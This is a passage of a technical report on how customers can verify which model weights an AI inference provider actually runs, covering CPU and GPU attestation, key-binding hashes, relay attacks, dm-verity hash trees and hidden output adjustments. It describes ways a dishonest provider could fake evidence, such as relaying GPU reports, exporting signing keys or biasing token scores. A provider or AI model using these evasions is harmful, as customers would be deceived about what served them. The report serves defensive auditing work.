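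In the test, the client chose the nonce for the CPU quote, but the server inside the VM chose the nonce for the GPU report. The client therefore had to trust the server's software to request a fresh report from the GPU, which is reasonable only if the CPU quote identifies that software.

The evaluators also tried to reproduce the measurements in the quote. They built a VM image, calculated one of its start-up measurements in advance, and found the same value in the quote. They also rebuilt from source code the Intel enclave that signs TDX quotes, and its measurement matched too. But Intel offered no comparable way to rebuild the TDX module, the software that isolates confidential VMs from the host. Google provided a tool for checking the VM's start-up firmware but didn't provide the firmware's source code. A customer could confirm that these two components had the expected digests but couldn't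 confirm what they did.

CENSUS also warns that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a CPU's attestation key, so Intel could sign a false quote that would pass verification. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but the hardware evidence still depends on Intel's honesty as well as on the chip.

The evaluators also found a bug in Intel's online verification service, which they reported to Intel and describe as non-malicious. They recommend checking the service's result against the original quote. They tested early preview machines, so some of the practical problems may since have disappeared. The closed firmware and the GPU's failure to attest the driver are more basic limits that better setup instructions would not remove.

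### What changes with Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the attestation process and resulting claims for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, as identical to Hopper's. A customer checking a model on one Blackwell GPU would therefore still learn nothing from the report about the weights or the signing key.

The more important change affects models that need several GPUs. Heron's 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16-bit precision, more than the 80 GB of memory on each H100 in the IBM and Ohio State tests. The 8-bit copy would take up 70 GB and could fit on one GPU, so a provider that wanted the simplest confidential setup would have another reason to use the quantized model.

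Protected PCIe, Hopper's multi-GPU option, assigns eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one confidential VM. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, it encrypts traffic between the VM and the GPUs but not among the GPUs. At that time, Blackwell's confidential mode allowed only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA's later article on hardware-rooted security describes confidential computing on two Blackwell systems, the HGX B200 and HGX B300, with up to eight GPUs per system and encrypted links between the GPUs.

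Both generations still used staging buffers as of driver version 590, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues. A planned replacement, Trusted I/O, would let an approved GPU access the confidential VM's memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. In February 2026, Linux gained initial support for this encryption and for device authentication. Trusted I/O would remove some of the complicated software where the researchers found exposed metadata, but it would not make the GPU measure the weights.

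Less is public about Rubin, the next generation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists it with Hopper and Blackwell as supporting confidential computing, but this doesn't establish which measurements a Rubin GPU reports. Customers therefore can't assume that it fills the gaps in the H100's evidence.

NVIDIA's current documentation also describes three ways to deploy confidential computing, which differ in whom an API customer must trust. Two of them run the workload in a confidential VM or a confidential pod (a protected group of containers), which isolates it from the host's software. The third is for AI laboratories and model providers that run their own dedicated hosts. It protects them from the infrastructure's owner, but it relies on their own host software and administrators being trustworthy. If Heron's provider used this third option, the customer would still have to trust the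 provider's staff, even if the GPU was genuine.

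## How the key and the weight hash are tied to the quote

The GPU report does not identify the model or the signing key, so the CPU's quote must identify both. The quote's report data field holds only 64 bytes on Intel TDX, so software inside the confidential VM fills it with a hash of everything the quote should cover and sends the values themselves to the customer separately.

### The binding formula

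*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) gives a complete formula for such a hash. The system runs a small language model on a CPU only. A customer and the owner of a private adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises the model) each check the confidential VM before sending it anything secret. The program in the VM hashes seven values: a protocol identifier, the verifier's nonce, the server's public key, a session identifier, the verifier's role, the name of the workload and a digest of the boot log.

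Heron's record would keep the protocol identifier, the nonce and a public key, and add the weight hash and the GPU evidence. It could do without the session, the role and the workload's name. It could also omit the digest of the boot log, because the customer can check the log against the measurements in the quote. The formula then becomes:

```
D = SHA-512(encode(label, K, W, G, n))
```

K is the public half of the inference signing key, W is the weight hash, G is a hash of the GPU reports and n is the verifier's nonce. The label identifies the protocol, so that nobody can pass off a hash made for another purpose as this one. The "encode" function writes each set of values in only one way and marks where each value ends. Without those marks, "12" followed by "3" would produce the same bytes as "1" followed by "23", and two different records could have the same hash. SHA-512 produces 64 bytes,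 exactly enough to fill the field.

The customer recomputes D and compares it with the report data. K, W and the GPU reports can reach the customer by any route, because changing any of them would change the hash.

### Where the key comes from

A matching hash proves that the measured program wrote K into the field, but not that the private key exists only inside the VM. The program might have received the key pair from outside or sent a copy out.

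In *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), Knauth, Steiner and colleagues address this in the program itself, which runs in an enclave, an earlier type of Intel TEE that protects a single program. The enclave generates a new key pair every time it starts and never saves it. Unless the source code is secret, anyone who doubts that the private key stays inside can read the code and use the measurement to confirm that the enclave started with it.

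The key also has to be unpredictable. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that AMD's firmware signs the report data without interpreting it, so a valid quote does not show how the software generated the key. The paper cites a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make some requests for random numbers return weak values and still report success. It does not claim that this fault exposed a key in any particular system.

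### One answer, from start-up to signature

Suppose Heron's provider has published the source code of its VM image, so that customers can calculate the expected measurements. The lease summary from the earlier example would then go through these steps (the digests are again invented):

1. On 4 May, heron-eu-07 starts. The hardware and the boot software measure the firmware, the kernel and the start-up files, including the inference program.
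2. The program generates the key pair for heron-key-31 in protected memory.
3. The program hashes the weights as it loads them and gets 9c41….
4. On 6 May, the customer's software sends the nonce 7be2….
5. The program passes the nonce to the VM's eight GPUs, collects their signed reports and hashes the list, which gives a61f….
6. The program computes D, which is 3d90…, and obtains a quote with D in the report data field. The enclave that signs the quote runs on the host machine but outside the VM, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).
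7. The customer's software receives the quote, the GPU reports, the public key, the weight hash and the boot log, and checks them.
8. The customer sends the lease clause. The program signs a payload containing 51d8… for the prompt, c3f6… for the answer and 9c41… for the weights. The customer verifies the signature with the public key from step 7.

Li and colleagues divide the check in step 7 into four conditions, all of which must hold: the quote's signature and certificates are valid, the platform's security status is acceptable, the measurements match the approved application, and the recomputed hash equals the report data. Heron's customer would also verify the GPU reports and compare 9c41… with the expected weight hash.

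The second condition caused trouble in practice because the cloud machine in the experiments reported an out-of-date platform, and the researchers had to relax their own policy to run the tests. Under the relaxed policy, the verifiers still rejected both a start with altered boot settings and a modified program that reported its original name. These were the only two altered starts tested, but they show that a program can't pass by claiming to be a different one.

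In step 8, the customer uses the key that the quote covers and does not look up heron-key-31 on the provider's list. Sharif's verification procedures lack this comparison.

### Where the weight hash can go

A weight hash can appear in a quote's report data field or elsewhere in the quote. Imamura describes several places for digests, each of which could hold a weight hash.

| Place | Who sets the value | Advantage | Weakness |
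|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | The hardware, as the VM starts | Fixed before the VM's software runs | Covers only the VM's initial memory |
| Runtime register | Measured software, while the VM runs | Nobody can erase an earlier entry | The customer needs the log, and the software must record every load |
| Host configuration field | The host machine, at launch | One VM image can serve many models | Has no effect unless software in the VM enforces it |
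| Report data | The program, for each quote | One hash covers the key and the weights | The program can write any value |

A small enough model can be part of the measured boot image. Li and colleagues put the application and the files it needs in a read-only image, which the boot software measures before starting it. Their base model has 0.6 billion parameters, stored at 4-bit precision. Heron's 140 GB of weights would be impractical to include in a boot image, so its provider would more likely measure a short digest of the weights disk at start-up and have the software check the disk against that digest.

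A runtime register works like a running total. To add an entry, the hardware hashes the register's old value together with the new digest and stores the result:

```
new value = H(old value, digest)
```

The final value depends on every entry and on their order. The customer repeats the calculation from the log of entries and compares the result with the register in the quote. Linux can add the entries itself through IMA, its file-measuring mechanism, so the inference program does not have to report its own files.

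Having the kernel measure the weight files matters if the provider cheats with a second model. Suppose heron-eu-07 loads the advertised weights at nine o'clock and a small model at ten. If the kernel measures both files, both digests stay in the log permanently. With report data alone, the program could keep writing the digest of the advertised weights, 9c41…, into every quote.

The host sets the configuration field (HOST_DATA on AMD, MR_CONFIG_ID on Intel), and the customer has no reason to trust the host. Confidential containers put a policy's digest in this field, and measured software in the VM refuses any policy with a different digest. A provider could use a weight hash the same way and run several models from one image, but the customer would have to know that the image refuses weights that don't match the hash.

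The key and the weight hash can go in separate fields. The chip signs the registers and the report data together, so a provider could put the public key in the report data and the weight hash in a runtime register. This is probably the best arrangement for a sceptical customer, because the program can't secretly remove an entry it has made in the register. It doesn't establish that the program computes with the hashed bytes, which depends on how the program loads them.

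### Three uses of the attested key

Once the quote covers a public key, the program can use the matching private key to secure a connection or to sign answers. It can also request a new quote for each answer instead of keeping a long-lived signing key. The choice determines what an auditor or a court can check months later.

Knauth and colleagues secure the connection with a method called RA-TLS. It builds on TLS, the protocol web connections use, in which the server proves its identity with a certificate. RA-TLS puts a hash of the server's public key in the report data and the attestation evidence in an extra field of the certificate. This lets the customer verify that the connection ends inside the attested enclave. The method needs no change to TLS itself, and the team built prototypes for three widely used TLS libraries.

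This is weak evidence for anyone but the customer. An auditor could check a saved certificate and conclude that an attested program had held that key. But both ends of a TLS connection hold the session keys that protect its contents, so the customer could have invented any answer and encrypted it convincingly.

A signed response is much more useful in a dispute, because only a holder of the private key can produce it. An auditor with the response, the quote, the GPU reports and the certificates can repeat the customer's checks without trusting the customer. The auditor still has to assume that the key stayed inside the VM while it was in use.

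The auditor also needs to know when the provider obtained the quote. The nonce doesn't help because the auditor didn't choose it, and the quote has no trustworthy clock. An entry in a public log would show that the quote existed by a certain date, and would make it harder for a provider to show different quotes to different customers. Trzupek's slides for the certificate company DigiCert, *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, show a deployment that submits its quote to Rekor, a public append-only log, before it receives the key that decrypts the model. The slides are a vendor's demonstration, so they show that the steps can work together but not how well they resist an attacker.

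*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* takes the third approach. It covers each answer with new evidence:

```
evidence = Sign(Hash(system prompt, input evidence, weight evidence, output), nonce)
```

The input evidence and weight evidence are earlier signed statements containing hashes of the input and the weights. With a hardware quote for every answer, the chip itself signs the answer's hash, so an auditor doesn't depend on a signing key that someone might have copied. The formula also covers the system prompt, which has no field in Sharif's record. If the prompt is secret, its owner has to publish a digest in advance for comparison.

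The researchers tested this with an Intel TDX machine, an NVIDIA H100 and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hashing the weights took about a minute at start-up. At the same rate, Heron would take eight or nine minutes. When several parties queried one party's document, hardware attestation added 0.07 to 0.13 percent to the running time. In a second task, which compared two parties' private data, attestation took about 10 milliseconds per party.

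These percentages make the method look better than it is, because the running time includes a second model that checks each answer for leaks and takes several times longer than the answer. But even compared with a two-second answer alone, 10 milliseconds is only about half a percent. The tests involved at most six parties at a time, so they don't show whether a busy commercial service could obtain quotes fast enough.

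The system can reduce the overhead in two ways. It can combine the hashes of several answers in a tree and obtain a single quote for the root. Each party then receives its own entry and the few neighbouring digests it needs to recompute the root, without learning the other parties' answers. The system can also create a signing key inside the VM, attest it once and use it to sign later statements, which reduced the overhead by a factor of about 24 in the first task. With this second method, later statements no longer get fresh quotes and, as with response signing, depend on the key staying inside the VM.

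Even if each answer comes with a new quote, the weight hash is still the one computed at start-up, and the customer still depends on the measured script to fill in the hashes correctly.

### How CPU and GPU evidence are joined

The formula contains a hash of the GPU reports, so nobody can replace them after the CPU has issued the quote. The hash does not prove that those GPUs run the model.

Intel offers a service called composite attestation that checks both kinds of evidence together. Software in the VM collects the quote and the GPU evidence separately and sends them to Intel. Intel verifies the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. NVIDIA returns a signed token, which Intel checks and places inside its own token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, the customer gets no token. Intel can use a local verifier instead,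 but the reference values and certificate status still come from NVIDIA.

The combined token shows that both sets of evidence passed. In Intel's sample, each GPU has its own device identifier, and the two GPUs shown have the same nonce. Neither GPU's entry identifies a VM or a session with a VM.

A shared nonce can't fill that gap because it isn't secret. Suppose heron-eu-07 sends its prompts to an unprotected GPU. The provider could forward the customer's nonce to a rented machine elsewhere, obtain a genuine H100 report and submit it with the quote from heron-eu-07. Both signatures would be valid and both nonces would match. The nonce proves that the report and the quote are recent, but not that they came from the same machine. Intel's documentation even allows the GPU to be "local or remote", provided that its driver runs on the same server as the GPU.

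This is another form of the relay attack described earlier. *PRA-TLS* lists protection against relay as a separate requirement from protection against replay.

The connection between the VM and the GPU depends on the driver, which is one endpoint of the encrypted session with the GPU. If the driver and the inference program accept reports only from the GPUs they use, a GPU report in the quote comes from the right hardware. The customer checks that the software does this through the CPU's measurement of it, because the GPU report identifies the driver's version but doesn't measure the driver code that runs on the CPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers in confidential VMs, accordingly treats the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine.

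A customer shouldn't treat a VM's working session with a GPU as proof that anyone checked the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, the user can mark a GPU as ready by hand.

Other designs must also join evidence from separate chips. In *CCxTrust*, Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024) combine evidence from a CPU's TEE and a TPM, and their threat model includes an attacker who links fabricated reports together. They claim a formal security proof for their protocol, but it covers only the CPU and the TPM, so it doesn't show whether a particular GPU serves a particular VM.

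### Relay attacks and the formal analyses

Researchers have studied the connection between the evidence and the machine most closely for TLS. Several of the analyses use ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks that misuse its messages, on the assumption that the cryptography is sound.

*Formal Proof of Insecurity of Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposal for Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) groups designs by whether attestation takes place before, during or after the TLS handshake (the opening exchange that sets up the session keys). In RA-TLS, it takes place before the handshake. Sardar (2025) reported that a draft for attestation during the handshake guaranteed fresh evidence, but a version of RA-TLS did not. Neither design tied the evidence to a specific connection.

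Sardar and colleagues then examined seven ways to do this during the handshake. The candidates used nonces, the server's public key, a value derived from the early handshake, and combinations of these. They report that all seven allow relay attacks. One of the seven combines the verifier's nonce with the server's public key, as does the formula for D.

The attack requires a copy of the server's private key, and the threat model allows that key to leak. An attacker with the key could accept the customer's connection on an ordinary machine, forward the nonce to the real VM and return the VM's quote. The quote contains the right nonce and public key, so the customer accepts it and sends the prompt to the attacker.

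Li and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion because they assume that the key stays inside the VM. If an attacker forwards a quote to a server with a different key, the recomputed hash doesn't match. If the attacker instead forwards encrypted traffic to the real VM, only the VM can decrypt it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also rates designs that bind the server's certificate as robust and designs that bind only a nonce as weak. Under its assumptions, an attacker needs physical access to extract the key.

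The two sides mainly disagree about whether the private key can leak. Assuming that it can seems more suitable for a customer who distrusts the model provider. Most of this literature treats the VM's software as trustworthy and the machine's owner as the attacker, but a model provider may have written the software itself and could build in a way to export the key. Only inspecting the measured program would rule that out.

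Vendors have taken the relay findings seriously. Cocos AI, which makes confidential computing software, published an advisory in March 2026, and the problem has a score of 7.5 out of 10 in a public vulnerability entry. The developers of one affected draft withdrew it in July, and in September the company Privasys moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. The ESORICS 2026 conference has accepted the technical paper. Sardar and colleagues expect higher scores for further vulnerabilities, but these estimates deserve more caution because they are the group's own and preliminary, and Sardar favours a rival design.

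Sardar (2026) lists Meta's AI system among the vulnerable implementations, despite an extensive review by the security firm Trail of Bits that did not use formal methods. In March, he described the system as using only the client's TLS nonce. By September, Sardar and colleagues listed an updated specification that combined a nonce with the server's public key, but they still consider this version vulnerable.

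The rival design performs attestation after the handshake, when both sides already share secret keys. The evidence can then include a value derived from those keys, which a relay attacker's separate connection would not have. Usama (2026) wrote on an IETF mailing list that the proposal uses an existing standard, RFC 9261, for this purpose. Formal analysis of the proposal was still in progress in early 2026.

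The IETF's SEAT working group is considering how to combine attestation with TLS. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft by Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026), sets out what such a protocol should achieve. A separate draft keeps attestation during the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the second round might stop relay attacks but would then make the first unnecessary.

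Gu, Chen and colleagues instead leave the TLS messages unchanged. The VM attests its temporary key share for each session, so a stolen certificate key is not enough to impersonate it. The handshake begins as usual while the client checks the evidence, but the client sends its final handshake message and any application data only after the check succeeds. This mechanism is not among the seven that Sardar and colleagues analysed.

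These protocols mainly protect the prompt. They do less for a signed answer, because the customer or an auditor may check it long after the connection has closed. If the real VM signed the lease summary, the signature remains valid even if an eavesdropper read the lease in transit. If the provider exported heron-key-31, a more secure connection would not reveal which machine wrote the summary.

### Which check catches which deception

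The table assumes that the customer performs every check in the worked example and that nobody has stolen a chip's attestation key.

| Dishonest deployment | Check that catches it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The quote comes from another machine, whose VM does not hold the signing key | Recompute the report data with the key that verifies the answers | A genuine VM could share its key |
| The program exports the private key | None in the evidence; someone has to inspect the measured program's source code | Weak random numbers could also expose the key |
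| The provider replays an old quote | Look for the customer's own nonce in the report data | Someone reading a published record did not choose its nonce |
| The VM loads different weights | Compare the attested weight hash with the expected one | The program must hash what it loads, and the customer must know what to expect |
| A second model in the same VM writes the answers | Read the runtime register's log, if the kernel records every file | The log does not show which model wrote an answer |
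| The GPU report comes from another machine | None in the GPU report; compare the measurements of the VM's driver and program with reference values | The approved software must accept reports only from the GPUs it uses |

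## What prototypes show about binding the running weights

Heron's inference program reads its 140 GB of weights from disk after the launch measurement is complete, so whoever controls the disk could change the files in between.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in confidential VMs, describes a way around this. The launch measurement can cover both the expected hash and the code that will check the data against it, so a customer can verify the check before the data arrives. A loader can check the data before the model starts, or the operating system can check each piece of the disk as the program reads it. Measured software can also hash the weights and report the result, leaving the customer to compare it with the expected hash.

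### A loader that checks the files first

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that uses a loader. CORDE's main purpose is to control what happens to users' data. The data stays inside a confidential VM unless CORDE first records what it will disclose, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read.

The model check is a small part of the design. The attested container image (a packaged program with its files) includes the expected model version and a digest of each model file. At start-up, the loader checks the downloaded weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into numbered pieces for the model) against these digests. It lets vLLM, a widely used inference program, load the model only if they match.

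The attestation for such a service covers the image, which contains the file digests, so the customer doesn't receive a separate weight hash. To serve a different model, the provider has to build a different image, which changes the evidence. A customer who has the image can look up which files should be loaded, but the image's digest alone only shows whether the image has changed.

The weak point of any such loader is the time between the check and the load. If the loader checks the files on a disk the host controls and vLLM then reads them again, the host could swap them in between. CORDE's inference containers keep temporary files in memory, which would prevent the swap if the weights are stored there too.

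Shiina and colleagues ran the system on one H100 with a 32-billion-parameter model. They report that recording disclosures made tasks take 0.44 percent longer, but they give no separate figure for checking the model files.

### A hash tree for 140 GB

The Linux mechanism dm-verity, which CENSUS suggested for protecting the driver, avoids the gap between check and load by checking each block of a read-only disk when a program reads it. Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect changes to their system software.

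The kernel needs a digest for every block, but the launch measurement has room for only one short value. A hash tree solves this. For Heron, the tree starts with 140 GB divided into blocks of 4,096 bytes. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so one block can hold the digests of 128 others, and each level of the tree is about 128 times smaller than the one below it.

| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
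| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Digests of the weight blocks | 267,029 |
| Second level of digests | 2,087 |
| Third level of digests | 17 |
| Top block | 1 |

The digest of the top block is the root. The four levels of digests take up 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB, which adds 0.79 percent to the storage. A binary tree would need 26 levels and about twice as much space for digests.

When vLLM reads a block of weights, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the digest stored one level up. It then checks the block containing that digest against the level above, and so on up to the root. If anything doesn't match, vLLM gets a read error instead of the data. vLLM needs no changes, because it reads the disk as usual.

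### What Modelwrap adds, and what it costs

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap prepares models for dm-verity. It downloads an exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and checks the files against the site's checksums. Then it arranges the files in a standard folder structure, writes them to a read-only disk image and calculates the root. Anyone can repeat these steps for an open model and should get the same root.

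The provider puts the root on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. This design resembles the server that Cai and colleagues sketched, in which each measured component checks the next. One VM image can serve many models because only the root and the disk have to change.

The company published its own benchmarks of the tool. The hash tree added about 0.8 percent to the image size, which agrees with the calculation above. Building the image took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model, a little over 4 minutes for a 183 GB model and about 13 and a half minutes for a 554 GB model. At these rates, Heron's image would take a little more than 3 minutes. The provider builds the image once for each version of a model.

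Verification also made loading take about 80 percent longer on fast solid-state storage when none of the model was already in the memory cache. According to the company, Linux 6.19 improves these verified reads by roughly 35 percent. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity has nothing left to check, so it doesn't slow down the answers.

dm-verity protects only the disk it is set up for, although Tinfoil describes the result as proof of exactly which model is running. The program could still read a second disk or download another model without changing the root hash on the command line. Customers also need to know that the measured software has no other source of weights, so an open inference program with a short, fixed start-up command matters as much to them as the hash tree.

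### Hashing the model in protected memory

*PAL*M*, a research prototype from the University of Waterloo, Aalto University and KTH, takes the reporting approach. Software in the confidential VM copies the model into protected memory, where the host can't change it, and then hashes it. The quote includes the hash, and the customer or an auditor decides whether the hash is the right one.

The researchers call their method property attestation. Each record covers an operation, its inputs and its outputs, so it can support a claim such as "this model gave this answer to this question". For a single answer, the software hashes four things:

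- the prompt
- the model
- the tokenizer
- the answer

The evidence also includes the GPU's attestation token and a challenge from whoever requested the record. For a chat, the software adds a hash of the whole conversation, since earlier messages affect later answers. This also makes it harder for a provider to run a prompt several times and show only the most convenient result.

The prototype ran on an Intel server with TDX and one 94 GB H100. The team tested three small models with and without the measurements. Both versions ran in a confidential VM, so the difference between them is the overhead of the measurements, not of confidential computing.

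| Model | Size | One prompt, without and with a record | 50-prompt session, without and with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 GB | 14.5 s and 43.3 s | 227.0 s and 256.2 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 GB | 22.1 s and 40.6 s | 471.2 s and 489.7 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 7.15 GB | 13.4 s and 29.9 s | 232.7 s and 249.4 s |

Creating a record for one prompt tripled the Llama run's time. The paper reports this as 66 percent overhead because it divides the extra time by the new total instead of the original time. The abstract reports less than 11 percent overhead for common operations, but the paper's table lists 11.4 percent for the Llama session, or about 13 percent of the original time.

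Almost all of the extra time went into hashing the weights, which requires reading every byte of the model. For Llama, hashing took 27 seconds, while the hardware evidence (the quote and the GPU token) took less than one second in total. At the same rate, hashing Heron would take about four minutes, roughly half the earlier estimate based on the semantic-computation prototype.

A commercial service could not add four minutes to each answer, so a provider would have to hash the weights once and reuse the digest, as in the 50-prompt session. If the provider reused it for a week, the added time per answer would be negligible, but the digest would be up to a week old.

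### Records for training and quantization

PAL*M can also produce records for the steps before deployment, including training, fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation. Quantization matters most here because it gives a provider a legitimate reason to serve weights with an unfamiliar hash. The quantization record identifies the method and contains hashes of the original model, the quantized model, the tokenizer and the settings. Quantizing the Llama model took 813 seconds with the record and 774 without.

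Because measured software performs the conversion, this is better evidence than the quantization record in Sharif's draft, which relies on the provider's own figures for rounding errors. A customer who trusts that software and recognises the original hash can accept the new hash without seeing either set of weights.

Large training datasets posed a different problem. They often don't fit in memory, and training programs read them from disk in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. The researchers used a multiset hash, which converts each item to a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

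```
MSH(items) = h(item 1) × h(item 2) × ... × h(item n)
```

The multiplication takes place in a finite field, a number system in which results never grow beyond a fixed size. Because the order of the items doesn't affect the product, the software attaches each item's position in the dataset to the item before hashing it, so that it can detect whether the host has swapped items around.

Each item took between 2 and 3 milliseconds. That added about 6 percent to the time to train GPT-2, a small older model, but about 60 percent to the much lighter work of preparing a dataset. The researchers suggest using the same method for weights too large to keep in memory, but did not test this.

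### What the formal proof assumes

The team also analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif. In the model, the attacker controls the host, the disk and the network. The analysis covered four versions, with the dataset either in memory or on disk and the outputs either public or secret.

The team used Tamarin to confirm that the secret keys stay secret and that an accepted quote comes from the VM image that started. They also confirmed that the quoting enclave signs only after checking the CPU's local report, and that the hashes in an accepted quote match the inputs and the output. They assumed one mathematical step, about the multiset hash, in the Tamarin model and proved it by hand.

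The result is useful against a dishonest host, but it depends on three assumptions that matter to a customer who distrusts the provider.

The software in the VM is trusted. In the Tamarin model, the output is by definition the result of applying the requested operation to the inputs. The proof shows that nobody can alter the result or its evidence afterwards, but it can't show that the prototype's Python code generates its answers with the weights it has hashed. Someone has to read the code to establish that, and the team planned to release the code only after peer review.

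The proof treats the VM and the GPU as a single trusted unit, so it doesn't cover an attacker who assigns a different GPU. It therefore leaves out the connection between them, which causes the most trouble when a customer tries to join CPU and GPU evidence. The researchers justify this by assuming that the VM and the GPU exchange keys before the VM launches. But Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that the driver starts this exchange from inside the VM, so the VM must already be running.

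The researchers also exclude side channels and physical attacks, such as placing a device on the memory bus. Many analyses of confidential VMs do the same, but the machine's owner is best placed to carry out a physical attack.

### The price of a confidential GPU

To offer any of this evidence, a provider has to run its GPUs in confidential mode, which adds performance overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measures this overhead on a server with eight B200 GPUs. The two authors work at Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting a low figure, but their method is careful. They compared runs on the same machine and disks, changing only whether confidential computing was on.

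Reported throughput losses were about 1 to 3 percent for a well-configured system and 30 to 40 percent for standard inference software. The GPU's arithmetic was hardly affected. Most of the difference came from the way the CPU gives the GPU its instructions.

Each instruction to start a piece of work crosses an encrypted channel, which increased the time per instruction from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. The delay adds up because a model can need nearly 200 such instructions for every step of an answer. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as one unit, the steps took only 4 percent longer.

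Real inference software falls between these extremes. Unmodified vLLM produced 1,772 tokens (pieces of text) per second without confidential mode and 1,179 with it. With patched software, a 72-billion-parameter model on a single GPU lost 0 to 1 percent of its speed in most tests and 6.5 percent in the worst. The patches were not yet standard, so a provider installing ordinary software today should expect the larger slowdown.

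When a model runs on several GPUs, the traffic between the GPUs also has to be encrypted. For a model with 229 billion parameters on eight GPUs, throughput fell by about 3 percent when answers were 2,048 tokens long. It fell by 14 percent when answers were 256 tokens long, because the GPUs exchange most data while reading the prompt. A short summary of a long lease would be close to the 14 percent case.

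The benchmark shows how much encryption slows the transfer of weights to the GPU, though it doesn't include attestation or VM start-up. The encrypted connection carried between 3.5 and 10 GB per second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 GB per second without encryption. At those speeds, Heron's weights would take between 14 and 40 seconds to transfer instead of about 3, which hardly matters if the model then runs for weeks.

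The slowdown from confidential mode matters much more to a provider that keeps switching models on the same GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested this on one H100 that served three models in turn. Without confidential mode, throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher, and about 70 percent of requests finished within 40 seconds, compared with 50 percent in confidential mode. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to encryption while models load.

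A provider that hashed the weights at every switch would lose still more time, so it would have a strong reason to reuse an old digest, even though customers most need a new one when switches are frequent. dm-verity's read-time checks suit this case better because the software can't load a block from the verified disk without checking it.

### Which digest identifies a model

All these methods need an expected value for comparison, which the publisher can supply for open models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how the company has done this since March 2025 for the models it publishes in its online catalogue. NVIDIA uses OpenSSF Model Signing, a format for signing all of a model's files together.

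The publisher signs a manifest that lists each file with its digest. The manifest covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, so the check fails if someone combines the genuine weights with a different tokenizer. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Anyone who downloads the model can verify it with free software.

Tinfoil correctly objects that this proves only that the files were correct when checked. But the two methods have different purposes. A customer can use the signed manifest to identify the files the publisher released, and dm-verity ensures that a server reads only those files from its disk.

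These methods produce different values for the same model. The manifest has one digest per file. Modelwrap's root covers a whole disk image, including folder names and file layout. The weight hash in Sharif's draft covers only the weight tensors. A customer can't compare these values directly and has to download the model and run the right tool.

PAL*M includes a possible solution, though only for datasets, in which measured software computes two kinds of digest from the same data and attests that both came from it. A similar record could connect a publisher's manifest to a dm-verity root, so that customers wouldn't each have to download 140 GB.

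Developers also have to choose between hashing files and hashing tensors. A file digest changes if someone splits the same weights into a different number of files, even though the model behaves the same. A tensor digest would stay the same if everyone calculated it the same way, but it would not detect a new tokenizer or configuration. A file digest that covers all the files, not only the weights, is more practical because anyone can check it with ordinary tools.

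### Same weights, different answers

A correct file digest does not rule out the 8-bit substitution, because some inference programs can convert weights to a lower precision while loading them. Heron's provider could store the full-precision files on a verified disk, pass every check and still run an 8-bit copy in the GPU's memory. A customer could detect this only from the program's settings, so it matters that CORDE's attestation covers the start-up commands.

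Several other changes also affect the answers without affecting the digest of the weight files:

| Change | Does the weight files' digest change? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stores an 8-bit copy | Yes | The digest itself |
| The program converts the weights to 8 bits while loading | No | The measured start-up settings |
| The program adds an adapter from a separate file | No | A digest of the adapter |
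| The provider changes the tokenizer | No | A digest that covers all the model's files |
| The provider changes the chat template, which arranges messages into the format the model expects | No | A digest of the template and the measured start-up settings |
| The provider changes the system prompt | No | A hash of the full prompt |
| The provider changes the sampling settings | No | A signed record of the settings |
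| The program adjusts the model's choices as it writes | No | Inspection of the measured program and its settings |

PAL*M's fine-tuning record has a place for an adapter's hash, but its record for a single answer lists only the model and the tokenizer. Unless the software treated the adapter as part of the model, the customer would see the base model's familiar hash and assume that nothing had been added.

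The same prompt can produce different answers even if nothing in the table changes, because sampling is usually random and other requests that the GPU processes at the same time can affect rounding. Shiina and colleagues turned off both sources of variation and ran 723 tasks on two versions of their system. The final responses matched in every case. An auditor with access to the weights could use similar settings to reproduce a disputed answer, but most services don't use them.

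The last row of the table is the hardest to detect from outside. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, explains why. Before a model picks each token, it gives every candidate a score, which the program converts into a probability. The program can add its own adjustment to these scores:

```
new score = old score + log(desired probability / original probability)
```

Suppose a customer asks Heron to recommend one of two insurers, and the model would choose each half of the time. Adding 0.47 to the first insurer's score and subtracting 0.92 from the second's raises the first insurer's chance of being recommended to 80 percent, without changing the weights or their hash.

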